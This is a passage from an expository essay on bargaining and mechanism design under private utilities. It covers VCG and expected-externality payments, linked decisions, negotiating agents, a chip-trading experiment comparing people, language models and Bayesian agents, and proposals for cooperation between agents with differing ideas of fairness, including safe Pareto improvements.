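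Suppose again that both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the price is 1/2. The buyer and seller trade only if the seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it, which happens a quarter of the time. The buyer values the object more than the seller does in half of all cases, so half of the worthwhile trades fail. For example, a seller at 0.6 and a buyer at 0.9 do not trade. When trades do happen, the average gap between the two values is 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the 1/6 that an oracle would allow.

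The best workable procedure achieves about 84% of the possible gains from trade, but it gives the traders a reason to quote prices that differ from their true values. The fixed price achieves nine percentage points less, but neither trader has to guess how the other will behave.

Someone still has to choose the price, and who chooses it affects how the gain is split. If the seller makes a final offer, a seller with value *v* does best to ask for (1 + *v*)/2. The expected total gain is still 1/8, but the seller takes two thirds of it, whereas the neutral price of 1/2 splits it evenly. The seller's price is also a kind of misreport, because it is higher than the lowest price the seller would accept.

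### Payments that make honesty pay

Ann and Ben are renting a flat together for a month and must choose between two. The one by the sea is worth €60 more to Ann than the one in town, and the one in town is worth €40 more to Ben. Each states how much more their favourite is worth to them. They rent the favourite of whoever states the higher figure, and that person pays the other's figure to an outsider. If both state their true values, they rent the flat by the sea and Ann pays €40.

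Neither can gain by lying. Ann's payment depends only on Ben's figure, so she can't lower it, and if she states less than €40, she loses a flat worth €60 to her that would have cost her €40. Ben can get the flat by stating more than €60, but then he pays €60 for something worth €40 to him. Lying doesn't help either of them whatever the other person states, so the scheme is strategyproof.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, chooses the outcome with the highest total stated value and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. Gibbard's theorem, which leaves few options besides lotteries over dictators, doesn't apply because the mechanism assumes that each agent's utility equals the value of the outcome to it minus what it pays. Endriss calls this form quasi-linear.

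#### Why the payments do not balance

Ann's €40 has to leave the household, because if Ben received it, he would state €59 instead of €40 and collect €59. After the payment, the two of them keep €20 of the €60 combined benefit from the sea flat. If they had tossed a coin and paid nobody, their expected combined benefit would have been €50.

Ann and Ben might hope to return the money without tempting either of them to lie. Each still does best by being honest if they receive the other's stated benefit from the chosen flat, minus a charge that can be any function of the other's figure alone. For the payments to add up to zero, the two charges must add up to the combined stated benefit from the chosen flat, which is the larger of the two figures.

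No choice of charges can achieve this. Suppose Ann's figure may be 20 or 60 and Ben's may be 40 or 80. If Ann's is 60 and Ben's is 40 in one case, and Ann's is 20 and Ben's is 80 in another, the charges in the two cases must total 60 + 80 = 140. If the figures are instead 60 and 80 in one case and 20 and 40 in the other, the charges must total 80 + 40 = 120. But each of the four figures appears once in each pair of cases, so the total charge must be the same for both pairs.

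With a buyer and a seller, the imbalance goes the other way. The buyer pays the seller's stated value and the seller receives the buyer's. If the seller states 0.30 and the buyer states 0.50, an outsider has to put in the difference of 0.20, which equals the whole gain from the trade. When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average subsidy is 1/6, the minimum that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for making every worthwhile trade possible.

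Ann and Ben could try to avoid the payment by making a side deal. Ben states €0, Ann gets the flat for free, and she gives him part of what she saved. But then they have to bargain over how much she gives him, and the payments were supposed to replace that bargaining.

The scheme also settles the welfare weights by assumption, because it adds up values in euros and counts a euro the same for everyone. If Ann is rich and Ben is poor, her €60 may show only that she has more to spend.

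#### Keeping the money between the agents

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, published a version called the expected-externality mechanism, in which money only moves between the agents. It pays each agent the average benefit that its statement brings to the others, averaged over everything the others might state. With two agents, each funds the other's reward but cannot influence its size, because that depends only on what the other states.

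For the buyer and the seller, with values *w* and *v* spread evenly between 0 and 1, it works as follows. They trade whenever *w* is above *v*. Whether or not they trade, the buyer pays the seller

1/4 + (*w*² − *v*²)/2.

The 1/4 is a fixed part of the payment that makes both sides do equally well on average. If the buyer states *r* and the seller is honest, the chance of a trade is *r*. The buyer's expected value from the trade is then *wr*, and the statement adds *r*²/2 to the payment. A small increase in *r* raises the expected value by *w* times the increase and the payment by about *r* times the increase, so the buyer does best by stating *r* = *w*. The same reasoning applies to the seller.

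Every worthwhile trade now takes place and the payments balance, but some traders would rather not take part. A buyer with value *w* expects to gain *w*²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if *w* is below about 0.41. A buyer with value 0.2 who meets a seller with value 0.5 pays 0.145 and gets nothing in return. Sellers with values above about 0.59 also expect to lose. Changing the fixed part of the payments would help one side at the other's expense.

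This matters less if the traders sign up before they learn their own values. Each then expects to gain 1/12, so both have a reason to join. The scheme also requires more than the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments do. Honesty is a trader's best strategy only if the other trader is honest too, and whoever sets the payments must know how likely each value is.

### Linking many decisions

A trader who expects to lose on one deal may expect to gain over a hundred deals, because unlucky values even out. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) describes another use for repetition, one that doesn't require money.

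In the paper's first example, two agents, say Ann and Ben, choose between two options, say two films. Each prefers one film to the other by either 1 or 2 units of utility, and each person's four possible preferences are equally likely. They would like to watch the film with the higher total utility and toss a coin if there is a tie. On a single evening this fails, because both would always claim a strong preference. The best they can do is vote and toss a coin when they disagree, which achieves 6/7 of the possible improvement over always tossing a coin.

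Now suppose they plan 40 evenings, each with a new pair of films. Each person must report a strong preference for the first film on exactly ten evenings, a weak preference for it on another ten, and likewise for the second film. Each evening, they watch the film the rule picks from their reports.

Ann could report a weak preference as strong, but she would then have to report a weak preference on another evening to make up for it. If Ben's reports are spread evenly, a weak report for a film gives her a 62.5% chance of seeing it and a strong one gives her 87.5%. Swapping the two reports therefore gains her 0.25 × 1 on the evening she cares less about and loses her 0.25 × 2 on the other, so she does better by telling the truth. To stay within the budget, Ann has to compare her own preferences on different evenings, but nobody has to compare her utility with Ben's.

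The proof for other problems uses the same idea. The agents must aim for a rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would raise one agent's expected utility without lowering another's. Suppose Ann could gain by shuffling her true preferences among the evenings. Ben would see the same mix of reports from her as before, so his expected utility wouldn't change. A rule with her shuffle built in would then be better for her and no worse for him, so the original rule could not have been efficient.

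#### How fast the loss shrinks

Ann's real preferences will rarely match her budget exactly, so she will sometimes have to lie. Suppose, looking only at the strength of her preferences, that she is equally likely to feel strongly or weakly each evening. On average, she will have to misreport on about four evenings out of 100, and on about 40 out of 10,000, which is only 0.4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that, in general, the share of forced lies, and with it the loss, shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of problems.

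Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* gets a better result for bargaining by giving the traders a slightly richer set of possible reports, which makes the loss shrink exponentially.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) claimed that agents would lie as rarely as their budgets allow, which turned out to be slightly wrong. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample with three decisions and a single agent. The agent is like a guest who must order dishes A, B and C once each over three days, but wants A on the first two days and B on the third. The guest could tell just one lie by ordering C on the second day. But if they can't stand C on days when they want A, they do better to order B on the second day and C on the third, which takes two lies.

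Agents may therefore lie more often than they have to. Ball and colleagues prove that they lie at most *m* − 1 times as often, where *m* is the number of different utility functions an agent might have. In the film example, which has four possible preferences, they lie at most three times as often. Since *m* doesn't grow with the number of problems, the share of lies still shrinks to zero and the main result still holds.

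#### Buying and selling many times

Jackson and Sonnenschein also apply the method to a buyer and a seller. The seller's value for each object is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the buyer's is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely. They want to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at the average of the two values. No procedure can achieve this for one object if both are free to walk away. If they decide many trades together, and each must report each of their five possible values for a fifth of the objects, the share of correct decisions approaches one as the number of objects grows.

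Some sellers could still regret joining. If a seller happens to value all 500 of her objects at 0.7 or more, she must report 0.1 for 100 of them and may have to sell those at a loss. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each trader cancel everything after seeing the results. Traders almost never do this when there are many objects. They can't cancel individual deals, because a seller could then lie about some objects and back out of the sales that went badly.

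The decisions don't have to take place at the same time. An agent can use its budget as the problems come up, but it gets no more strong reports once it has used them up. This works only if the agents are patient, since an impatient agent cares mostly about the first few decisions.

#### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes that the agents face many separate problems of the same kind and that their utilities add up across them. Each agent's preferences in one problem must be independent of the other agents' preferences and of its own preferences in other problems. Each agent must also know its own preferences, and learning what the others know must not change them. The theorem does not apply if two films in a row are by a director Ann loves, or if she would like a film less after learning that Ben hated it.

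The most demanding assumption is that everyone knows how often each agent has each preference. Suppose Ben feels strongly about three quarters of the films, but his budget lets him report a strong preference for only half. He must then report a strong preference as a weak one on a quarter of the evenings, however many evenings there are. The agents therefore need an accurate summary of what an oracle would report across all the decisions, though not its report on each one. Ben also has a reason to mislead whoever compiles that summary.

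The theorem also limits which fairness rules the agents can use. A rule is efficient on average only if it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with the same welfare weights in every problem. The Nash rule generally doesn't do this if the agents apply it to each problem separately, because its weights depend on how much each agent gains. They can instead apply it once, to their average gains over the whole series, which fixes the weights for every problem. Linking then implements the rule with those weights, but it doesn't determine whether the agents should choose them with the Nash rule or another one.

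Under these assumptions, Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that an agent who lies as rarely as its budget allows will get close to its target utility whatever the others do. With three or more agents, the guarantee requires the procedure to check whether some of them are coordinating their reports. If a group's reports stray too far from the expected pattern, the procedure replaces them with random ones.

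### Offers that resemble the other side's

All the procedures so far need someone to set the rules, such as who cuts the cake or how many strong reports each agent has. Negotiators who only exchange offers can also make trade-offs without knowing each other's utility functions. *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Negotiation Trade-Offs* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2000) describes an early method for software agents that bargain over several issues, such as the price of a service, its quality, the delivery time and the penalty for breaking the contract.

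Each agent scores a contract by adding up its scores for the issues, weighted by how much it cares about each. It doesn't know the other agent's weights. When it isn't ready to concede, it considers all the contracts worth exactly as much to it as its last offer, and proposes the one most similar to the other agent's last proposal.

Suppose Ann is buying a repair from Ben. Prices run from €100 to €200, and delivery takes between zero and ten days. A quarter of Ann's score depends on price and three quarters on speed. Ben wants a high price and more time, with three quarters of his score depending on price and a quarter on time. Ann has offered €120 for delivery in two days, which she scores at 0.8 and Ben scores at 0.2. Ben has asked for €180 and four days.

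Among the contracts that Ann scores at 0.8, the closest to Ben's proposal is €180 for delivery on the same day, if she weights both issues equally when measuring closeness. This contract raises Ben's score from 0.2 to 0.6 and keeps Ann's at 0.8, even though she never learned that he cares mainly about the price. If both had cared about the issues in the same proportions, every contract that Ann scores at 0.8 would have scored 0.2 for Ben, so the search would not have raised his score.

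To find such a contract, the program starts from the other side's last proposal and generates random variations that are each slightly better for its own side. It keeps the one most similar to the original proposal and repeats the process until it reaches its target score.

In tests with four issues, Faratin and colleagues varied what the negotiating program knew about the weights the other side gave each issue. When the program searched thoroughly, knowing only the order of the weights worked about as well as knowing their exact values. Wrong weights led to significantly worse offers for the other side, so an agent that knows nothing about the weights does better by treating all issues as equally important than by guessing.

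They then let agents with different strategies negotiate. Each agent's score ran from 0 to 1, so splitting every issue evenly would give a joint score of 1. The best pairs made trade-offs until the two sides' offers stopped getting closer, then conceded a little. When one such agent met an agent that alternated between trade-offs and concessions, they reached a joint score of 1.27. Two agents that chose at random between the two kinds of move reached 0.99. The best pairs took longer, needing 20 rounds compared with 13 for two alternating agents.

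These small simulations used only linear scoring functions and measured joint gains rather than fairness. The method brings agents closer to the frontier but gives no rule for choosing a point on it, and the outcome depends on who concedes first. It also assumes that the other side's proposals reflect its real preferences. In a longer version of the paper, *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Issue Trade-Offs in Automated Negotiations*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings acknowledge that misreports are a concern but set out to solve a different problem. They also note that a seller who opens with a higher demand would do better.

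### People, language models and Bayesian agents

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an experiment first released in 2025 to measure how much real negotiators lose when they don't know each other's utilities. Groups of three players traded coloured chips, and each player began with ten of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everybody, while each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. The players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine offers in each game, and they couldn't talk.

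The researchers recruited 216 people, who each played two games and received their gains from one of them in cash. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of "Bayesian" agents, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent starts with every combination of values that the other players might have and rules some out after each offer, even if the offer is refused. Suppose a player is offered five red chips for four green ones. The four green chips are worth $2.00 in total, so accepting makes sense only if a red chip is worth more than $0.40 to that player. If the player refuses, the others conclude that it is worth $0.40 or less.

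The table shows the average share of the maximum total gain that each kind of group achieved. The maximum is the largest total gain possible if someone knows all the values and nobody ends up with less than they started with.

| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

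People and GPT-4o did about equally well but bargained differently. In the game with three colours, people's accepted offers earned them $1.21 on average, and their rejected offers would have earned them $1.83. GPT-4o demanded much less. Its accepted offers earned it only $0.44 on average, and it gave away nearly 1.8 chips for each one it received. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted its offers. The Bayesian agents tried to earn more than $3 from each offer, and although other players often refused, these agents still earned the most overall.

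People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. Anybody can check whether a trade meets this standard of equal numbers without knowing either side's utilities. But the standard is crude, because a one-for-one swap can give most of the gain to one side. If Ann values red at $0.90 and blue at $0.80, and Ben values red at $0.20 and blue at $0.70, swapping one of her blue chips for one of his red ones earns her $0.10 and him $0.50.

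The Bayesian agents accepted every offer that benefited them and correctly assumed that the others did the same. Real negotiators may lack this advantage. The agents would draw the wrong conclusions about a player who refuses good offers to seem hard to please. Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the agents would do against such a player. The two language models also date from May 2024, and newer ones may bargain quite differently.

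### Which trade-offs the procedures resolve

The two payment schemes can meet the strictest reading of "fully resolve" for one rule, maximising the total value in money. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments always lead to the right decision, but Ann and Ben may have to give up more money than the decision is worth to them. The expected-externality payments keep the money between the two of them, provided they commit before they know their values.

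Linking fails the strict reading because the agents must sometimes lie, and for the same reason its average result isn't exactly right after any finite number of decisions. It does meet the reading that allows a margin of error, for any rule that maximises a sum with fixed weights. However small a margin the agents choose, enough decisions will bring their average utilities within that margin of the right result. Linking needs more than one decision, so it can't help a couple who have only one inheritance to divide.

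Divide-and-choose, posted prices and similar offers don't reliably meet any of the readings if the goal is one of the four bargaining rules. But if Ann and Ben call a division fair if each gets at least half by their own valuation, divide-and-choose always lets them reach a fair division. In doing so, they reject premise 1, because their standard doesn't require one particular outcome calculated from both utility functions.

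None of these procedures can correct Ben's mistakes about his own preferences. If his view of the flat in town is as unsettled as the Murcia students' valuations of poor health, he may honestly state €40 today and €60 next week. The payments remove his reason to lie, but the choice of flat still depends on whichever figure he happens to give.

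## Bargaining between agents who disagree about what is fair

Suppose Ann and Ben know each other's utilities exactly, and Ben's *a* is 1/2. Ann thinks the Nash rule is fair, which gives her 0.67 of the good, and Ben thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is fair, which gives her 0.62. If both refuse anything less than what they consider their fair share, they get nothing. But if Ben always gives way, people who deal with him will have a reason to adopt whatever view of fairness benefits them.

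### Unfair deals that cost both sides

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a middle course. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and can make binding agreements because they can read each other's source code. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. With Ann's total listed first, the agents get (12, 12) if they cooperate in every round. Without a deal, they defect in every round and get (8, 8).

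Ann considers (12, 12) fair. Ben could offer to defect only once if she always cooperates, which would give her 9 and him 14. That is better for Ann than no deal, but if her code accepts such offers, everyone who reads it will make them.

Suppose Ben sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. (The game can't produce exactly these payoffs, but they serve as an illustration.) Ann should still refuse, because Ben would get more than the 12 she thinks he deserves, and other agents would learn that they can gain by disagreeing with her. But she can accept (10, 11). This is worse for her than (11, 13), but Ben also gets less than 12, so he gains nothing from his view of fairness. Ben can accept it for the same reason, since Ann gets less than the 11 he thinks she deserves. Both do better than they would without a deal.

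Yudkowsky's principle is to accept a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair deal. To apply it, Ann only needs to know whether Ben would prefer the fair deal to the one on offer, so she doesn't need to compare her units of utility with his. The principle doesn't determine which deal is fair. Because utilities have no common scale, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of fairness.

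To find a compromise, each agent can prepare a list of deals that starts with the one it thinks fair and gets steadily worse for both sides. Suppose Ann uses Yudkowsky's sample list, which begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with her payoff first. Each step lowers her payoff by 2 and Ben's by 1. Ben's list starts at (94, 106), and each step lowers his payoff by 2 and Ann's by 1. After six steps, both lists reach (88, 94), and they can agree on that. If Ben had claimed more by starting at (91, 109), the lists would have met at (82, 91) after nine steps, leaving him with 91 instead of 94.

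The penalty works only if it accounts for Ben's other opportunities. Suppose Ann sells paperclips and offers Ben half as many as he wants at an unfairly low price. She hasn't penalised him if he can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms.

### Giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed a variant that wastes less. Each agent names the deal it considers fair and receives what the other agent thinks it deserves. If Ann names (12, 12) and Ben names (11, 13), she gets 11 and he gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). In the example with lists, they would get (94, 100) instead of (88, 94). Armstrong notes that agents can't do better than this if neither may get more than the other considers fair.

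Ben can't gain by claiming more, because his claim affects only Ann's payoff. But for the same reason, he can hurt her without lowering his own payoff. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents who maximise their own utility but break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. A pirate would claim that Ann deserves barely more than she would get without a deal, and would still receive 12. Ben could also threaten to lower his estimate of what she deserves unless she raises hers. Under Yudkowsky's version, Ben always loses something by hurting Ann, and even a tiny loss would deter a pirate.

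Armstrong replied that threats are possible under any system if the agents can negotiate beforehand. Even with random dictatorship, Ben could promise to be a kinder dictator if Ann promises the same.

Another reason Yudkowsky wanted a larger penalty is that some agents will accept almost anything. Suppose Ben gets 100 from everyone if he makes an honest claim. If he claims that (94, 106) is fair, he gets 106 from these pushovers and 94 from agents who use a list like Ann's. He then gains on average by exaggerating only if more than half of the agents he meets are pushovers. Under Armstrong's variant, he would still get 100 from the other agents, so he would gain by exaggerating if there were any pushovers at all. Once every agent exaggerated in this way, any two who met would get only 94 each.

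The commenter who brought up the pirates thought that agents who perfectly understood each other's code could reduce the penalty almost to zero, so the two proposals would be nearly the same. The less the agents can trust each other's code or communications, the larger the penalty has to be.

### Fair sets

Ann's and Ben's lists might have no outcome in common. Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a condition that guarantees some overlap. Its oracles are related to the reflective oracles of the first section and don't report utilities. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, although it may be exploiting others. Under the condition, at least one outcome belongs to every player's fair set, and the procedure picks one on the Pareto frontier of these shared outcomes.

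The condition concerns how a player can respond to the others. For every combination of strategies, there must be a set of replies that the player finds acceptable, and an outcome belongs to its fair set exactly when its own strategy is one of these replies. The set of replies must never be empty. If two replies are acceptable, so is any random mixture of them. Finally, the acceptable replies must not change abruptly as the others change their strategies. (Formally, the function that gives the replies must have a closed graph.)

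The condition requires that, whatever the others do, a player can always act in a way that leaves it feeling unexploited. A player breaks the condition if it feels exploited whenever it gets less than full cooperation would yield, because it can't force the others to cooperate. If every player meets the condition, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is an acceptable reply to the others', and this combination belongs to every fair set.

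In Garrabrant's second example, two players each choose how often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A player's utility is twice the other's probability of cooperating minus its own, so both get 1 if they always cooperate and 0 if they never do. Each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. It therefore won't let the other get more than 0.8, and it lowers this limit by 0.1 for every unit by which its own utility falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each of them a utility *u* such that

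*u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*).

This gives 0.9*u* = 0.69, so *u* is about 0.767. Each player wanted only a 10% exemption from cooperating, but together they lose almost a quarter of what always cooperating would have given them. Most of the loss comes from the disagreement rather than the penalty, since each would get only 0.8 under Armstrong's variant.

The procedure doesn't protect players who are too generous. In another of Garrabrant's examples, one player considers any outcome fair if it cooperates. The other player may then cooperate or defect, and the payoffs can be anything from 1 each to 2 for the other player and −1 for the generous one. All of these outcomes are Pareto optimal, so the procedure chooses among them arbitrarily.

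Garrabrant's introduction to the series points out that fair sets make dividing gains fairly an individual problem instead of a group one. Each player can state its own standard without first agreeing on a rule with the others. To apply a limit such as 0.8, though, a player still has to know the other player's utilities.

### Accepting unfair offers by lottery

If Ben makes Ann a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, they can't work through a list of compromises, but Ann can create a compromise by randomizing whether she accepts. Suppose a fair deal would give each of them a gain of 10, and Ben offers a deal that gives him 15 and her 4. If Ann accepts with a probability just under 2/3, Ben's expected gain is just under 10, so he would have done better to make the fair offer. Ann's expected gain is about 2.67, whereas she would get nothing by refusing outright.

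In general, the probability of acceptance must be slightly below the proposer's gain from the fair deal divided by its gain from the actual offer. An offer that gave Ben 12 would have a just under 5/6 chance of being accepted, and one that gave him 18 a just under 5/9 chance. Small disagreements therefore cause little loss. If Ann demands the 0.67 of the good that the Nash rule gives her, and Ben thinks she deserves 0.62, he can accept about 93% of the time.

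Ann can only calculate these probabilities if she knows how much Ben gains. If the unfair offer is really worth 20 to him, the fair deal is still worth 10, and Ann accepts the unfair offer two thirds of the time, his expected gain is 13.3, so he does better by making the unfair offer. Ann can deter him again by accepting just under half the time, but her expected gain then falls from 2.67 to just under 2. If she doesn't know whether the offer is worth 15 or 20 to Ben, she has to choose between the lower probability, which deters him in both cases, and a higher one, which he can exploit if the offer is worth 20.

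This also gives Ben a reason to seem more averse to risk than he is, whereas under the Nash rule he gained by seeming less averse. Suppose Ann considers an equal split fair and Ben demands three quarters of the good. If his *a* is 1, half the good is worth 67% as much to him as three quarters, but if his *a* is 1/2, it is worth 82% as much. By pretending that his *a* is 1/2 when it is 1, he can raise Ann's chance of accepting to 82% and his expected share to 0.61.

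#### Whether the other side will respond

The lottery deters Ben only if he takes it into account before making his offer. If he is a stranger who has already committed to his offer, and they will never meet again, rejecting it a third of the time lowers Ann's expected gain from 4 to 2.67 without changing his offer. Critics therefore object that the method assumes either repeated dealings, in which Ben can learn how Ann behaves, or an opponent who reasons as she does.

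A further objection is that if Ann can influence Ben's offers by rejecting some of them, she has reason to hold out for more than a fair share. Defenders reply that if Ben reasons as she does, her decision to hold out is evidence that he will too, and they will often fail to agree. If she aims for the fair split, he is more likely to do the same. Defenders add that habitually responding this way can establish a norm that makes unfair offers unprofitable for everyone.

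This reply works for agents who are similar or share a norm, but in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) doubts that we can assume either. Even agents who accept the same decision theory may model a negotiation differently or have met different kinds of opponents. Ann also cannot assume that Ben will choose the best response to her policy. She refuses to adapt her policy to his because he could exploit that, and he may refuse for the same reason. He may also expect most people to give in to an unconditional demand and decide that the occasional failure is worth it.

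The same dispute came up in 2026 in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group in London. One reader argued that intelligent agents would solve the problem with the lottery. The agenda's author replied that an unfair commitment is irrational only for someone who knows that Ann uses the lottery. Ben might have made his commitment when he expected her to use another policy.

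The lottery limits the damage when Ben has made such a mistake, because Ann still accepts most moderately unfair offers. But it can't guarantee that he will make fair offers.

### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents trained separately may well end up with different views of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when they do in an early experiment, reported in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They used a simple game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

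Bach gives the larger total payoff and Stravinsky the larger minimum. The Nash rule maximises the product of the two payoffs, which is 4 for either concert, but a fair coin toss between them gives (3, 1.5) on average, with a product of 4.5. All three standards are reasonable, but they select Bach, Stravinsky and the coin toss respectively. If the concerts gave (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, any standard that treats the players alike would select the coin toss, so there would be nothing to disagree about.

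Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents to play this game repeatedly. They also used a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents can take some coins only by stepping on them together, which produces the largest total reward but favours one agent. Each agent can also take coins of its own colour by itself. An agent that cares about equality will sometimes let the less favoured agent take its own coins without punishing it.

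For comparison, Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin game in which both sides agree on what cooperation means. Agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met in these games. In the games with several possible standards of fairness, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the version of the coin game with several standards, some agents punished partners for following a different standard, as if they had cheated.

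The researchers then gave each agent a set of standards instead of one. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own set. This greatly improved cooperation, and the agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no standard in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent willing to maximise either the total or a measure that penalises inequality will end up using the second if its partner accepts nothing else. Yudkowsky's principle forbids this kind of concession, since the stubborn partner loses nothing by refusing to compromise. In the concert game, suppose the second player thinks (2, 2) is fair but the first insists on Bach. The second player could accept Bach just under half the time, which would keep the first player's average payoff just below 2. This would protect the second player from exploitation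 but reduce its own average payoff to about 0.5.

The experiment assumed that every agent knew the others' rewards, which is much of what an oracle would provide. The agents still failed to cooperate because they applied different standards of fairness. The agents were simple and the researchers chose their standards, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how often more capable agents would disagree.

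### Improvements that don't depend on who is right

Ann and Ben may be able to reduce the harm from disagreement without settling what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two countries about to fight over a territory. They could avoid the war by holding a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every agent at least as well off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

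The idea grew out of Caspar Oesterheld's work on "surrogate goals", which began in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent that fears threats can build a successor that cares slightly more about something new and harmless than about what others might threaten. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then target the harmless thing. The successor gives in as often as the original agent would have, but a threat that is carried out does much less damage.

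#### A game with the same choices and better results

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to construct a safe Pareto improvement for the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. If both dare, they get (−9, −9), and if both swerve, they get (3, 3). If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each driver may expect the other to swerve, so they can't agree on what would happen by default and may reject any fixed compromise.

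In this version, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never do this voluntarily, since swerving is always better. But if the drivers can make binding agreements and transfer utility to each other, they can use the extra outcome. They each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and commit to produce the payoffs on the right:

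| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 units of utility in return, which changes the payoffs from (8, 0) to (5, 3). If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. This lottery has an expected utility of −2 for each driver.

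Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, which only changes the scale of each driver's utilities. The drivers therefore have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and both should expect the new game to go as the old one would have. Both drivers' new payoffs are at least as high as the old ones in every row, so nobody has to predict the outcome to see that neither driver will be worse off.

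The drivers can reach an agreement without sharing an idea of fairness, but the agreement has to be based on accurate estimates of their utilities. If the second driver values the transfers differently from what the agreement assumes, the new payoffs may no longer be a rescaled copy of the old ones, and the drivers may play differently. The territorial lottery requires less information, because the countries only have to agree on the odds of winning a war and prefer the lottery to a war with the same odds.

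Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider agents who, before playing a game, sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result. With such contracts, improvements exist in almost every game where the total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, allowing transfers between the players made improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did.

#### What agents can guarantee themselves

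DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether agents would choose safe improvements without first agreeing jointly to do so. In their main example, two people each have a program that arranges a meeting for them. Meeting in the first slot is worth (3, 1), the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1). If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Although each program can read the other's code, this may still happen if each person expects the other to give way, because the first program may insist on the first slot and the second on the second.

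The researchers add a second stage. If the programs' original choices clash, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set may depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the shared outcomes. Otherwise, the original choices stand.

The programs could still fail to agree at this stage, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each person can avoid the worst results. In the scheduling example, every efficient outcome gives each person at least 1. The first program can safely add outcomes to its set that give the second person exactly 1 and the first person 1 or more. The second person gains nothing by exploiting this, because they could have had 1 by giving in. The second program can do the same with the roles reversed. Both sets then contain (1, 1), so neither person gets less than 1.

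This resembles Yudkowsky's principle, since a program concedes only where the other side wouldn't gain from being stubborn. A more generous program could backfire. If the first program also accepted an outcome worth 2 to the second person, the second program would have a reason to stop accepting the first slot.

The proof assumes that the agents don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate, and that the programs can read each other's code without error. The guarantee is also modest: it is worth 1 to each person, while a coin toss between the first two slots would be worth 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, in games of this kind, there are always beliefs under which the agents get no more than the guarantee, even after several rounds of renegotiation.

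The result guarantees nothing to Ann and Ben, who are dividing a single good. Giving the whole good to either of them is efficient, so the worst efficient outcome for each is to get none of it, which is also what happens if the talks fail. The guarantee would help if failed talks led to an expensive lawsuit that left each of them worse off than if they had let the other have the whole good.

#### Why agents might refuse an improvement

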